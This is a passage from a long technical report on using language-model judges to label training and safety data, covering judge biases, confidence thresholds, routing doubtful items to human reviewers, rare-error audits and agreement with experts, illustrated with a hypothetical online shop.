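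Omar and colleagues found signs of this in a dataset where 123 people rated whether chatbot conversations were safe. Four judges passed when the test drew labels from everyone. The researchers then repeated the test within 13 groups defined by age, education, gender and race, and only Gemma 3 12B passed in all of them. Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Terra failed only among Latinx annotators, and GPT-5.6 Luna failed in three groups, including that one. All the failures were by small margins, and a judge that must pass 13 tests is more likely to fail one by chance. Still, three judges failed in the same group, which is a good reason to collect more labels from it. The shop could run the same check on groups such as agents who handle damage claims.

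### Airbnb's correlation

At Airbnb, people and a model both scored agents' labels for consistency. Zhao and colleagues report a correlation above 0.90 between the two sets of scores and cite it in support of using the model as a filter. Each score is an average, giving the percentage of labels that the people or the model found consistent.

| Annotation | Model, labelled at once | People, labelled at once | Model, labelled later | People, labelled later |
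|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred draft | 62.6 | 72.3 | 61.0 | 72.8 |
| Adoption | 76.7 | 74.2 | 75.1 | 75.2 |
| Relevance of articles | 91.7 | 97.5 | 91.7 | 98.5 |
| Missing knowledge | 76.1 | 76.8 | 57.6 | 70.3 |

The correlation across these eight pairs is about 0.90. It shows that the model and the people broadly agree on which kinds of annotation are more reliable, but not that they object to the same labels. For preferences labelled at once, people would object to 277 labels in 1,000 and the model to 374. If the model's 374 include all 277, the two agree on 903 labels. If there is no overlap, they agree on only 349. If they object independently, they agree on about 556. All three cases produce the same averages and therefore the same correlation.

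This matters because the filter keeps or rejects each label individually. Correlation also doesn't measure whether one set of scores is higher overall than the other. The model's score was lower than the human score in seven of the eight pairs, by almost 13 points for missing knowledge labelled later.

The same paper has more direct evidence for two other automatic evaluators, which score how helpful a reply is. Each agreed with expert labels about 80% of the time, but scoring helpfulness is a different task from filtering, and the paper gives no kappa. Zhao and colleagues could settle the question for the filter by reporting how many labels both the model and the people accepted, how many both rejected, and how many only one of them rejected.

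### Position and length

A judge's choice may depend on which answer comes first. The usual check is to show the judge each pair in both orders. If it picks the first-listed answer in both orders, it is choosing by position.

Zarei, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries*, gave four judges pairs of summaries of 200 science articles from *The Guardian*. When the judges had to choose a winner, swapping the order of the summaries reversed between 24% and 53% of verdicts, depending on the judge and the prompt layout. The summaries in each pair were very similar and about the same length, so other tasks may produce fewer reversals. But *LLMAdBench* (2026), which compares chatbot answers containing advertising, also found an average error of 31% across eight judges after a swap, and 24% for the most stable judge.

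The position a judge favours can depend on the prompt's layout. Zarei and colleagues found that judges leaned towards the summary next to the article in seven of the eight combinations of judge and layout they tried. DeepSeek V3.1 favoured the first summary when the article came before the pair and the second when it came after. The size of a model's bias can vary too. In *BayesJudge* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 picked the second summary in both orders 794 times and the first only once. On MT-Bench, Norman and colleagues found that the same model's choices were within about four percentage points of an even split between positions. The shop should therefore repeat the check whenever it changes the prompt or the model.

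A judge that wrongly favours the first answer half the time and the second answer the other half looks balanced, so an even split can hide position bias. The share of verdicts that reverse when the answers are swapped is more informative. Repeating a test in the same order doesn't reveal the bias either. Qwen 3 8B was the most repeatable judge that Norman and colleagues tested, scoring 0.992 out of 1, but it also had the strongest position bias.

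If the shop always puts the new model's draft first, position bias becomes a systematic error that favours or penalises the new model. Random ordering turns most of it into random error, which does less harm. Asking the judge about each pair in both orders and dropping pairs whose verdicts reverse removes more of the error, but it doubles the calls to the judge from 10,000 to 20,000 a week. At a reversal rate of 30%, the shop also loses 3,000 labels a week.

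Zarei and colleagues let judges call two summaries equal and had them reflect on each criterion before giving a verdict. Together, these changes cut disagreement between verdicts in the two orders by 44% to 65%. But this measures only consistency, so a judge that called every pair equal would score perfectly.

Judges may also favour longer answers. In the same experiment, the longer summary won 74% of the pairs with a clear winner, although winners were on average only 13 or 14 words longer than losers. When the researchers held every summary to about a tenth of its article's length, the figure fell to 57%. Some of the original preference may have been reasonable, since a longer summary can include more facts. Norman and colleagues found almost no relation between length and verdict on MT-Bench. Correlations were below 0.011 for all 21 judges, compared with about 0.25 for the summaries whose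 length was not controlled. They used a single prompt and warn against concluding that the problem has gone away.

The shop can check a judge for length bias in two ways. It can add an empty sentence, such as a second thank-you, to a reply and see whether the judge prefers the padded version. It can also compare the judge's choices with reviewers' choices on the same pairs. If reviewers choose the longer reply 60% of the time and the judge 74%, the 14-point difference suggests the judge favours length. This bias would matter in the broken lamp example, where the wrong answer also has the long apology. Judges may also favour answers from related models, which matters most when a company retrains repeatedly.

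### Training one model on each set of labels

All these tests examine labels, but the shop cares about the assistant trained on them. A more direct test is to train two copies of the same model on the same pairs of answers, one with human labels and one with the judge's, and then have people compare the two models' responses without knowing which model wrote which.

*RLAIF vs. RLHF* made this comparison in 2023. According to *Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE* (2025), people had no statistically significant preference between the model trained on AI labels and the one trained on human labels for summaries or helpful conversation, and they rated the AI-labelled model as more harmless. The survey *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* still relies on this early result. The lack of a significant difference doesn't prove that the models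 were equally good, and summarising and general conversation rarely depend on a company's private rules.

A later paper, *RLTHF* (Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2025), found a gap on one task and almost none on another. The researchers used GPT-4o to label two public datasets, one of conversations and one of summaries. They trained models on different mixes of AI and human labels and measured how often each model's answers beat the starting model's.

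| Labels used in training | Conversations | Summaries |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o only | 49.2% | 59.2% |
| GPT-4o, plus 6–7% human labels on random items | 52.5% | 59.8% |
| GPT-4o, plus 6–7% human labels on items it probably got wrong | 58.1% | 62.3% |
| Human only | 55.7% | 60.2% |

For conversations, training on human labels improved on the starting model but training on GPT-4o's labels alone did not, and the gap between the two was 6.5 points. For summaries, the gap was only 1 point. Yet GPT-4o agreed with the human labels at similar rates, about 75% for conversations and 79% for summaries. Raw agreement is therefore a poor guide to how well training will work. The kinds of items a judge gets wrong probably matter as much as how many it gets wrong.

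The mix with targeted human labels beat the fully human set on both tasks. Xu and colleagues suggest this is because the original human labels contained errors too, and their method left out many doubtful examples. But another model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, decided all the winners, and people might have ranked the four versions differently.

*Low-Resource Preference Adaptation of LLMs via Activation-Based Label Propagation* (2026) did include a small test with human evaluators. A simple classifier labelled the training data using a language model's internal activity. The researchers trained one model on these labels and another on 50,000 original labels from the same collection of conversations that Xu and colleagues used. With a training method called IPO, evaluators preferred the model trained on machine-made labels 76.2% of the time. With direct preference optimisation, which was more sensitive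 to wrong labels, that model did worse than the one trained on the original labels. The training method can therefore affect whether machine labels are good enough, and a company that changes its method should repeat the comparison.

Xu and colleagues' labeller and Skywork's judges were from the GPT-4o generation, so the gap on general tasks may well be smaller now.

To run its own comparison, the shop could collect 5,000 human labels over ten weeks, have the judge label the same pairs, and train one model on each set. Reviewers could then compare the two models' replies to 400 new conversations, which would give the win rate a margin of error of about five percentage points. That might be enough to detect a gap as large as the one Xu and colleagues found for conversations, but not the smaller one they found for summaries. Narrowing the margin to two points would take about 2,400 comparisons.

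Using a judge for some of these comparisons would reduce the need for human labels only to a limited extent. *ABC-Align* (2026) cites a 2025 proof that when a judge is no more accurate than the model it is grading, no unbiased method of correcting the judge's errors can cut the number of human labels needed by more than half. In that case, 400 human comparisons with a judge could be as informative as at most 800 without one.

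The overall win rate could also hide the fault that the shop most needs to find. If one conversation in 100 involves a customer reporting after day 30 that goods arrived broken, a random set of 400 will contain about four. The model trained on the judge's labels could refuse all four customers and still win overall because its replies are more polite. The shop therefore needs a separate set of damage claims, large enough to evaluate on its own.

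## Deciding which items people still label

A judge that passes these tests will still get some conversations wrong, and the shop's reviewers have time for only 500 of the 10,000 it handles each week. Routing means deciding for each item whether a judge or a reviewer labels it. The gain depends on how people compare with the judge on the items they receive:

gain in accuracy = share of items that go to people × (people's accuracy on those items − the judge's accuracy on them)

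Suppose the judge is right on 90% of all conversations and reviewers on 95%. If reviewers label 500 random conversations, they produce 25 more correct labels than the judge would have. If a rule can find 500 conversations on which the judge is right only 60% of the time and reviewers 90%, labeling those instead produces 150 more.

### Sending the least confident labels to people

The simplest rule is that reviewers label the items on which the judge's confidence falls below a threshold, and the judge labels the rest. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, tested this rule at Google DeepMind on 1,918 sentences from answers that Google's chatbot gave in late 2023 and early 2024. The task was to say whether each sentence was accurate. Three trained fact-checkers had already labelled every sentence, and their majority verdict counted as correct.

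The AI rater was a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro that searched the web before giving a verdict. The researchers ran it 50 times per sentence, discarded badly formatted outputs and took the majority verdict. Its confidence was the share of the remaining runs that agreed with that verdict, which ranged from 0.5 to 1. The same sentences also received an average of 5.5 ratings each from crowd workers.

The AI rater was right on 87.7% of the sentences and the crowd workers' majority on 80.6%, so a company that had to choose one would choose the AI. But on the 280 sentences where the AI's confidence was 0.62 or lower, people scored 71.3% and the AI 60.5%. Giving those sentences to people therefore adds

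(280 / 1,918) × (71.3 − 60.5) = 0.146 × 10.8 ≈ 1.6 points

This accounts for the rise from 87.7% to 89.3% that Jain and colleagues observed. If people had labelled 280 random sentences instead, accuracy would have fallen to about 86.7%, because people were less accurate than the AI on average.

The 280 sentences needed about 1,540 ratings, or 61 hours of work at 25.2 ratings an hour. This produced about 30 more correct labels, so each extra correct label took about two hours and would cost about $30 at $15 an hour.

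More practised raters reduced the work needed. In a later round, people from the same pool scored 74.1% on the 280 sentences with a single rating each, which raised overall accuracy to 89.7%. Raters in that round averaged 13 ratings an hour, so 280 ratings would take about 22 hours and add 38 correct labels. The shop may get better value from one experienced support agent than from five newcomers.

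The gain is probably slightly overstated, because the researchers chose the threshold of 0.62 on the same sentences they used to measure accuracy. But a range of thresholds below 0.74 also beat the AI alone, so the improvement doesn't depend on choosing exactly 0.62.

One of the two conditions Jain and colleagues name for a gain is calibrated confidence, which means that labels with a confidence of 0.8 are right about 80% of the time. To find the doubtful items, it is enough that labels with lower confidence are wrong more often. Calibration matters when a company reads confidence as a probability, for example by assuming that at most 10% of the labels above a threshold of 0.9 are wrong.

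The other condition is that people's errors differ from the AI's. If people made exactly the same errors, the extra hours would change nothing. Among the 280 sentences, single ratings from an earlier round were right on 61.5% of those the AI got wrong and about 71% of those it got right. Replacing the AI's labels with these ratings would correct about 68 of its 111 errors and introduce errors in about 49 of its 169 correct labels, for a net gain of about 20 correct labels.

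### Setting a threshold that keeps a promise

The source of the confidence number matters a lot. Asking the judge to state its confidence is easy but unreliable. In *Decomposing LLM-Judge Uncertainty to Target Expert Labels*, Lail (2026) had GPT-5.6 Terra predict the rolls of 500 loaded three-sided dice from short descriptions. The model's stated confidence averaged 91 out of 100 when the description contained no information, and 15 when it nearly revealed the answer.

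In *Trust or Escalate*, Jung, Brahman and Choi (2024) prompt the judge five times, each time with examples labelled by a different person, and average the probabilities it gives to each answer. Confidence is low when the five simulated annotators disagree. For GPT-4-turbo comparing chatbot answers, this method cut the average gap between confidence and accuracy from about 22 points to 9.5.

Their main contribution is a way to choose the threshold so that the labels above it meet a chosen level of agreement with people:

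P(judge agrees with people, given confidence ≥ λ) ≥ 1 − α

Here λ is the threshold and α is the disagreement the company will accept. The company also picks δ, the risk that the guarantee fails because the calibration set, a sample of human-labelled items, is unrepresentative by chance.

Suppose the shop sets both α and δ to 10% and has 500 human-labelled conversations. It starts with a very high threshold and lowers it in steps. At each step, it counts the judge's labels above the threshold and how many of them disagree with the human labels, then calculates an upper limit for the true disagreement rate. It stops at the last threshold where that limit is no more than 10%.

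For example, 200 conversations might qualify at a threshold of 0.9, and the judge might disagree with people on 12 of them. The observed disagreement rate is then 6% and the upper limit is about 8.8%, so the shop can try a lower threshold. At 0.8, 300 conversations qualify and the judge disagrees with people on 25. The observed rate is 8.3%, but the upper limit of about 10.8% is too high, so the shop keeps the threshold at 0.9.

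Using the upper limit makes the procedure much more likely to meet its target. Jung and colleagues tested the procedure on summary comparisons with a target of 90% agreement, using 1,000 random splits of the data with 500 calibration items each. It met the target in 90.8% of the splits. Choosing the lowest threshold at which GPT-4-turbo's observed disagreement was below 10% met the target in only 47.5%.

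A stricter guarantee leaves more items for people to label. "Escalate" in the paper's title means passing doubtful items from a cheap judge to a stronger one. Items that no judge can label confidently stay unlabelled, and a company could give those to people. Jung and colleagues measured how many items were left unlabelled in real chatbot conversations, using Mistral-7B, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4-turbo as judges. The last column applies their figures to the shop's weekly volume.

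| Target agreement | Share the judges labelled | Left over from 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 75% | 91.4% | 860 |
| 80% | 72.1% | 2,790 |
| 85% | 55.4% | 4,460 |
| 90% | 31.8% | 6,820 |

With enough reviewers for only 500 conversations, the shop couldn't meet even the lowest of these targets for all of its conversations. Current judges would probably label more, but some of the remaining doubt comes from the items themselves. In a separate check, an average of 90% of annotators agreed with the majority on items the judges labelled, compared with 82% on items the judges left unlabelled. Reviewers would therefore get the items they are most likely to disagree on.

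The guarantee also covers only the average over all accepted labels. If the judge labels 6,000 conversations and disagrees with people on 5% of them, it meets a 90% agreement target, but those 300 disagreements could include every conversation with a customer who has a broken lamp.

### When the traffic changes

The guarantee assumes that the calibration items and the later ones come from the same mix. Suppose that, among the shop's confident labels, the judge is wrong on 4% of ordinary returns and 40% of damage claims. When damage claims make up 1% of these labels, the overall error rate is 4.4%. If a supplier switches to flimsy packaging and their share rises to 20%, the error rate becomes 11.2%. The guarantee of 90% agreement then no longer holds, even though the judge and the threshold haven't changed.

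A new version of the assistant can have the same effect even if customers ask the same questions. *Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025) explains that a new model may write in a different style or at a different length, so the judge's biases may affect its scores differently. Jung and colleagues tested one such change by calibrating on answers from some chatbots and testing on answers from others. Their method still met its targets in more than 90% of runs. That is encouraging, but the test didn't cover a change in the shop's policy or in the kinds of complaints it receives.

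The remedy is to collect some new labels and set the threshold again. In *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify*, Afrin and Shihab (2026) fitted an adjustment to judges' confidence scores on one type of task and applied it to another. The transferred adjustment did harm in 34% of cases, while one fitted on 16 labels from the new task did harm in 9%. Most of their judges were small models, so the exact rates may not apply to stronger ones.

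*JEV-as-a-Judge* (Li, Miao and colleagues, 2026) tests JEV, a cheap judge that returns only a choice and its probabilities. The system keeps JEV's confident verdicts and sends the other items to GPT-6. On 1,610 comparisons, the pair was 0.9 points more accurate than GPT-6 alone at 41% of the cost, and 31% of the items went to GPT-6. The researchers then reset the confidence threshold for two new sets of questions, using 100 labels from each. The pair still matched GPT-6's accuracy, but 74% of the items went to GPT-6. If a team sent those items to human reviewers instead and had planned for the original 31%, it would need more than twice the reviewer hours it had planned.

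### Using disagreement between judges

A company can also compare several judges and send people the items on which the judges disagree. *Double Triangle Annotation* (2026) does this for historical documents, using agreement between independent models instead of one model's confidence. Reviewers see two conflicting answers, so they have less reason to accept either automatically.

This rule needs no confidence scores, but it works only to the extent that the judges make different mistakes. Kohli's nine judges were worth about two independent votes. Judges can also disagree on too many items for people to label. The three judges reading company accounts left 44% of items unsettled. Some pipelines therefore send doubtful items to a stronger model next. *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain* (Xu, Lu and colleagues, 2025) passes a reward model's uncertain comparisons to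 a reasoning judge, which worked better than passing on random ones at the same cost. This can improve training, but it adds no human oversight because no person sees the doubtful items.

Disagreement has two causes that call for different responses. Judges may disagree about the lamp because none of them has seen the damage rule, and one label from an agent who knows the rule would settle it. They may also disagree about a jokey reply because people do too, and another label would then add one more opinion without resolving the disagreement.

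Lail tried to separate the two using 3,113 pairs of sentences, each labelled by 100 people, and a model that predicted how those people's answers were distributed. When a tenth of the pairs could get another label, choosing those where the model's prediction had the least evidence behind it removed 83% more error than choosing those with the greatest total uncertainty. But choosing the pairs with the fewest existing labels did about as well. A small company could start with that rule and give its reviewers the kinds of conversation that its gold set covers least.

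### Predicting where a human label helps most

A more complex approach is to train a separate model to predict when a person is needed. *LLM Performance Predictors* (Bachar, Levi and colleagues, 2026) describes one for content moderation. It combines the judge's probabilities and stated confidence with two flags, which the judge can raise when the evidence is incomplete or the policy doesn't cover the case. The flags also help separate cases that need a reviewer, such as one with a missing photograph, from those that need a change to the policy.

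The predictor helps decide which items are worth paying people to review. If reviewers are always right, a review is worth paying for when the chance that the judge is wrong, multiplied by the cost of an error, exceeds the cost of the review. If a review costs the shop $5 and a wrong label costs it $25, the shop should review items with more than a 20% chance of error. If reviewers are right only 90% of the time, the cut-off rises to 30%.

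GPT-4o-mini got 150 of about 900 text items wrong. The published scores imply that the best simple confidence rule caught 117 of these errors with 331 reviews, and that the learned rule caught 105 with 148 reviews, less than half as many.

Bachar and colleagues report that costs fell from $132 to $38, but their formula counts the benefit of each caught error twice. They assume that a review costs 0.64 times as much as an undetected error. If the benefit is counted once, the learned rule costs the equivalent of 140 undetected errors, compared with 245 for the simple rule and 150 for trusting the model on everything. The learned rule therefore saves little, and the simple rule is worse than having no reviewers. Review saves much more when errors are expensive. On a harder set of short videos, the learned rule was worse than simple confidence at ranking some models' errors.

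All these rules try to find wrong labels, but the shop wants a better assistant. In *Hybrid Preferences*, Miranda, Wang and colleagues (2025) describe HyPER, a method that directly targets the trained model's performance. They collected more than 10,000 pairs of answers and had both crowd workers and GPT-4 label them. They then built many training sets that mixed human and GPT-4 labels, trained a reward model on each, and scored it on RewardBench, a public test of reward models.

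The performance predictor is a quadratic regression trained on these results. Its inputs are counts of the items that went to people, grouped by features such as prompt length and the similarity of the two answers. It estimates the score a reward model would reach after training on a given mix. The routing search generates many possible mixes and picks the one with the highest predicted score, without training a reward model on each.

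*Hybrid preferences* (Miranda, 2024) reports that the chosen mixes of human and AI labels beat both all-human and all-AI labels by 7% to 13% on RewardBench, and by 2% to 3% on other benchmarks where the reward models had to pick the best of several answers. On the researchers' own dataset, a mix with about 37% human labels was enough to beat using only human labels.

Human labels helped most on prompts that raised moderate safety concerns or were moderately complex. Miranda suggests that simple prompts may not need a person, while the most complex ones may be at least as hard for people as for the model. The DeepMind results fit this explanation, since people also did worse on the sentences that were difficult for the AI. For the shop, an order that combines a late return, a partial refund and a broken item may be a better use of a reviewer's time than a simple late return or a forty-message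 dispute.

HyPER's predictor estimates which labels raise a benchmark score, and a rare mistake about a suicidal customer may hardly affect that score, so its predictions don't justify leaving the gravest safety cases to judges alone. The benchmark, RewardBench, also doesn't cover the shop's damage rule. To use HyPER for its own purposes, the shop would need to replace the benchmark with its own test set and train enough reward models to fit the predictor.

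### Confidence tiers at a bank

*MAFA* (Hegazy, Rodrigues and Naeem) describes routing in daily use at JPMorgan Chase. The system labels customers' messages by topic, which is simpler than comparing two replies. Four models propose labels and a fifth makes the final choice. The system then assigns a confidence tier based on how much the models agree, their scores and past accuracy.

| Confidence | Share of messages | What happens |
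|---|---|---|
| High | 85% | The system accepts the label |
| Medium | 10% | The system accepts the label and flags it for occasional audits |
| Low | 5% | A person reviews the label |

The bank had a backlog of about a million messages, and five annotators could label only about 13,000 a week. The system cleared the backlog. Its labels agreed with people's 86% of the time, while the annotators had agreed with one another 72% of the time.

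Hegazy and colleagues estimate that the system saves 5,187 hours of work a year. They take the 150 hours a week that annotators used to spend, subtract 7.5 hours, multiply by 52 weeks and then subtract 30% because people may need to review that share. They don't explain the 7.5 hours, and they say the system runs for 1.5 hours a week and the review takes about one hour. Elsewhere they say 5% or 8% needs human judgement. The saving is clearly large, but the paper doesn't establish how much work people still do.

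The system and the annotators disagree on 14% of messages, but people review only 5%, so the tiers leave at least 9% of messages with unreviewed labels that annotators would dispute. That is about 105,000 of the 1,169,000 messages processed so far. Many of these disputes may be matters of opinion, given how often the annotators disagreed with one another. Agreement within the high tier would be a much better guide to safety than the overall figure of 86%.

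In the researchers' analysis, 42% of the mistakes came from messages about products or services that were missing from the list of topics. Sending more of these messages to reviewers would help only if someone could also add the missing topics.

### Errors the judge makes with high confidence

In the DeepMind study, the AI rater made 236 errors. About 111 were among the 280 sentences that went to people. The other 125, more than half, were among the 1,638 sentences where the AI's confidence was above the threshold. A higher threshold wouldn't have solved this, because the AI was right on about 92% of those sentences and crowd workers on about 82%. If crowd workers had labelled all of them, they would have made about 292 errors instead of the AI's 125.

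Newer judges still make confident errors. Li and colleagues found that GPT-6 had a confidence of 0.9 or more on 25% to 41% of the comparisons it got wrong. *Evaluating Decision Models for Text Annotation in Computational Social Science* (2026) reports that, on an empathy-recognition task, JEV gave 78% of items a confidence of at least 0.9 but was right on 38% of those. At those rates, a rule that sent every item below 0.9 to a person would accept about 4,800 wrong labels in a set of 10,000.

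Asking other judges rarely exposes these errors. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) compares the errors on which JEV was most confident with the answers of three other language models. Those models gave the same wrong answer 96% of the time, compared with about 50% if the errors were independent. For a similar model from Perplexity, the figure was 86.5%. More expensive models from the same three developers also repeated the errors.

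People may share the model's bias, and standard routing methods don't deal directly with this case. *JABER* (2026) addresses it by starting from an existing label and choosing which check to run next. At the shop, checking the damage policy would expose a misunderstanding that a second reviewer might share.

If the judge prefers the polite refusal in the lamp conversation with a confidence of 0.97, the label passes a confidence threshold, and a predictor trained on a gold set without damage claims has no basis for flagging the conversation. A reviewer will see it only if the shop selects it without relying on the judge's confidence, for example by having a person check every damage claim or by auditing conversations at random.

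## Safety, policy and expert checks that people keep

Random audits can find errors that a judge makes with full confidence, but they find rare errors slowly. Which items people should check depends on what knowledge they have that the judge lacks. Safety reviewers look for replies that could hurt someone, policy reviewers compare replies with the company's rules, and specialists such as dietitians, doctors or teachers decide whether the content is right.

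### Finding rare safety errors

Suppose the shop's assistant writes 100,000 replies over ten weeks and 0.5% of them break a safety rule, for example by telling a customer to keep using a lamp that smokes. A judge catches 80% of these violations and wrongly flags 2% of the other replies.

| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violations | 400 | 100 | 500 |
| Acceptable replies | 1,990 | 97,510 | 99,500 |
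| Total | 2,390 | 97,610 | 100,000 |

Only about one in six flags is correct. Training on unchecked flags would teach the shop's assistant to avoid 1,990 good replies, so someone has to read the flagged replies first.

The 100 missed violations are harder to find, because they make up about 0.1% of the passed replies. The chance that n random checks include at least one is

1 − (1 − 100/97,610)ⁿ

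This reaches 95% at about 2,900 checks, which would find three violations on average. If reviewers recognise only 80% of the violations they read, they need more than 3,600 checks.

Reading the flags and 2,900 random replies takes 5,290 reviews, but the shop's reviewers can do only 5,000 in ten weeks. A smaller sample is weak evidence, because even if reviewers check 500 passed replies and find nothing wrong, 0.6% of all passed replies could still be violations, which would mean nearly 600 were missed.

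A more cautious judge misses fewer violations but gives people more flagged replies to read. If 500 of 100,000 replies are violations, a judge that catches 95% of them and wrongly flags 10% of the good replies misses only 25. People then have 10,425 flagged replies to read, and they need to check more than 10,000 random unflagged replies for a 95% chance of finding at least one of the 25.

Reviewers find more violations when they check the replies most likely to contain them. Suppose a search for words such as "smoke", "shock" and "hurt myself" picks out 2,000 passed replies that contain 60 of the missed violations. A random sample of 100 of those replies then has a 95% chance of including at least one violation. The shop still needs the wider sample to find dangers that nobody thought to search for.

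### What judges see and what they overlook

Automated judges can match specialists when grading conversations about a known danger. VERA-MH tests how chatbots respond to simulated users at risk of suicide. Clinicians who rated the same conversations had a chance-corrected agreement of 0.77, and *VERA-MH* (2026) reports at least 0.77 between clinicians and judges. Its developers achieved this partly by narrowing the questions in the scoring guide. In the validation study, *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (2026), the judge also agreed with the clinicians' consensus in the vast majority of cases. But these conversations were about suicide risk, and a judge that grades them well may still miss a single sentence about wanting to die in a message about something else.

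The assistant's reply to that message could be polite and correct about the returns policy but say nothing about the threat. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) tested whether judges catch such omissions in medical notes. They built 500 pairs of notes that differed in one fact, which they had removed, added or altered. A judge that guessed would score the flawed note lower in 50% of pairs. The eight judge designs they tested did so in 79% to 94% of pairs when a fact was added or altered, but in only 50% to 63% when one was missing.

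Rewording the question, taking votes and optimising the prompt without changing the task didn't make the model usable for detecting omissions. Having it list the facts in the transcript and then look for each one in the note helped. The more sensitive of two such methods caught 36.9% of the notes with omissions and wrongly flagged 6.2% of complete ones. Physicians seem less prone to missing omissions. Fox and colleagues cite an experiment with planted errors in which physicians caught omissions about as often as factual mistakes.

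The shop can do the same by asking the judge whether the customer mentions self-harm and, if so, whether the reply gives a crisis line's number, instead of asking whether anything is missing. This works for dangers on the list, which people have to keep extending. Human labels are also useful for training here, since HyPER's gains were largest on prompts with moderate safety concerns.

### Judges that read the policy

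Older moderation software learned from thousands of labelled posts, so a change of policy meant collecting new labels. A policy-reading judge receives the policy in its prompt along with the item, so people can change what it enforces by editing the policy text. It can return a verdict, the clause it applied and a short reason.

*Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline* (Kath, Badhe and colleagues, 2026) surveys the use of language models in content moderation. Large models are slow and expensive, so platforms typically use small ones for most posts and save the large ones for sarcasm, cultural references and complicated harassment. Large models also summarise evidence for human moderators and draft explanations for users who appeal.

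Two models can apply the same rule with different strictness. Kath and colleagues describe a 2025 comparison in which some models trained to follow instructions labelled too few posts as abusive, while models also trained on human feedback, such as GPT-3.5, labelled too many. The direction of the error stayed the same across datasets and prompts.

Newer models also differ in how strictly they judge. *MAM-AI* (2026) compared five AI judges with physicians on 6,853 decisions about whether an answer met a written criterion. GPT-5 marked criteria as met nearly 19 percentage points less often than the physicians did, while the largest open models were too lenient. The shop should therefore compare its judge's pass rate with its reviewers' on the same replies before relying on the judge's flags or passes.

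Model judges and people can agree very often when the criteria are specific and the judge has all the information. In *Are LLMs Ready to Assist Physicians?* (2026), GPT-5.4-mini and trained annotators gave the same verdict on 3,685 of 3,864 items, or 95.4%. People may therefore add little by repeating such checks one by one, although all the answers came from one model and the figure isn't corrected for chance. Moderation can be less clear-cut, as in the test by Omar and colleagues, where the judges failed on hate speech.

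### Silent, outdated and conflicting rules

A judge that follows a policy exactly will also follow its mistakes. *JHealthBench-L* (Hisada, Orimo and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect of such mistakes using 79 conversations adapted for Japan from HealthBench, a test of health advice with criteria written by physicians. A judge graded the same answers against both a plain translation of the criteria and a version corrected by Japanese physicians.

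Verdicts changed 17.7% of the time on criteria whose text had changed, compared with 7.3% when the judge regraded answers against identical criteria. In a case of chest pain, the translated criterion required Brazil's emergency numbers, and none of 54 answers met it. The corrected criterion required Japan's number, 119, and 48 of the same answers met it. But across the whole test the models' average score rose by only 0.027 and their ranking stayed much the same, so an average on a dashboard would have hidden the fault. The shop would have a similar problem if it extended the limit for damage claims from 60 to 90 days and nobody updated the judge's prompt.

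Rules can also contradict each other. More than a third of the problems that Hisada and colleagues corrected came from the original criteria. In one conversation, one criterion awarded seven points for stopping a medicine and another deducted ten for it. A judge can apply both and produce a score, but someone who understands the treatment has to decide which criterion is wrong.

Having experts write the criteria doesn't prevent this. *Position* (2026) compared the 985 clinical criteria in a related test, HealthBench Professional, with medical guidelines. The guidelines contradicted 28 criteria and didn't mention 67. A language model made these comparisons and the researchers checked them, allowing for an error rate of up to 3%.

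Gaps in a policy may be the most common of these faults in everyday work, and missing topics caused many of the labelling mistakes at JPMorgan Chase. A judge can flag cases the policy doesn't cover, as the content moderation judge did, but it has no authority to invent the missing rule.

Models can draft the repairs. Hisada and colleagues had GPT-5.5 search Japanese medical sources and propose new wording. Specialists adopted its proposals for 80.7% of criteria and rewrote 4.4% from scratch, keeping the plain translation for most of the rest. The model mostly added detail. Physicians had to decide how many points each criterion was worth, split criteria that combined several demands, and remove redundant or inappropriate ones. At the shop, a judge could propose a clause about boxes that customers open late, and the returns manager would decide whether to adopt it.

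### How judges compare with experts

Expert labels cost the most, so companies have the strongest reason to automate them. An early comparison of GPT-4 with experts was discouraging. In *Limitations of the LLM-as-a-Judge Approach for Evaluating LLM Outputs*, Szymanski, Ziems and colleagues (2024) asked ten dietitians and ten clinical psychologists to compare pairs of AI answers to 25 prompts in their field, and had GPT-4 judge the same pairs.

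| Agreement on the better answer | Dietetics | Mental health |
|---|---|---|
| Experts with one another | 75% | 72% |
| GPT-4 with experts | 64% | 60% |
| GPT-4, told to act as an expert, with experts | 68% | 64% |
| GPT-4 with lay people | 80% | 80% |

The four-point gain from the expert role amounts to only one prompt out of 25 in each field. GPT-4's choices were closer to those of lay people than to those of experts, perhaps because its developers had relied on lay people for preference labels. GPT-4 overlooked problems that the experts raised in their explanations. One psychologist, for example, called an answer harmful because it suggested a diagnosis from a couple of vague symptoms. GPT-4 also tended to treat more detail as greater clarity, while the experts wanted answers a client could take in.

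On many tasks, later judges agree with experts about as often as experts agree with one another. Borgohain and Mariathas (2026), in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, report that GPT-4.1 agreed with physicians 55% to 75% of the time, the same range as physicians with one another. It scored 0.709 on a measure that weights met and unmet criteria equally. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) repeated the check on 6,200 physician grades and got 0.707. *A Scoping Review of LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare and the MedJUDGE Framework* (2026), which covers 49 studies, also found little difference between judge-expert and expert-expert agreement on complex reasoning.

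Matching the rate at which experts agree with each other is a modest standard when they often disagree, as they did on 22.5% of HealthBench cases. Some of this disagreement is avoidable. Missing context or ambiguous wording more than doubled the odds that physicians would disagree, while real medical uncertainty had no measurable effect. When its reviewers disagree about a damage claim, the shop should first check whether they have the photograph and the delivery date.

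In Hisada and colleagues' results for 2026 models, nine judge set-ups, including GPT-6.1-Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, scored between 0.795 and 0.851 against physicians' labels, while two physicians compared with each other scored 0.756. These scores are not directly comparable, because the judges were compared with labels that a further review had corrected, and the physicians with each other's uncorrected first answers. If two people are each right 86% of the time and their errors are independent, they agree on only 0.86² + 0.14², or about 76%, of yes-or-no questions. On that assumption, a single physician would match the corrected labels about as well as the best judge.

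The best judge was a fairly small open model, Qwen3.8-27B, with its reasoning switched off, and GPT-6.1-Sol came last. So a company can't assume the most capable model makes the best judge.

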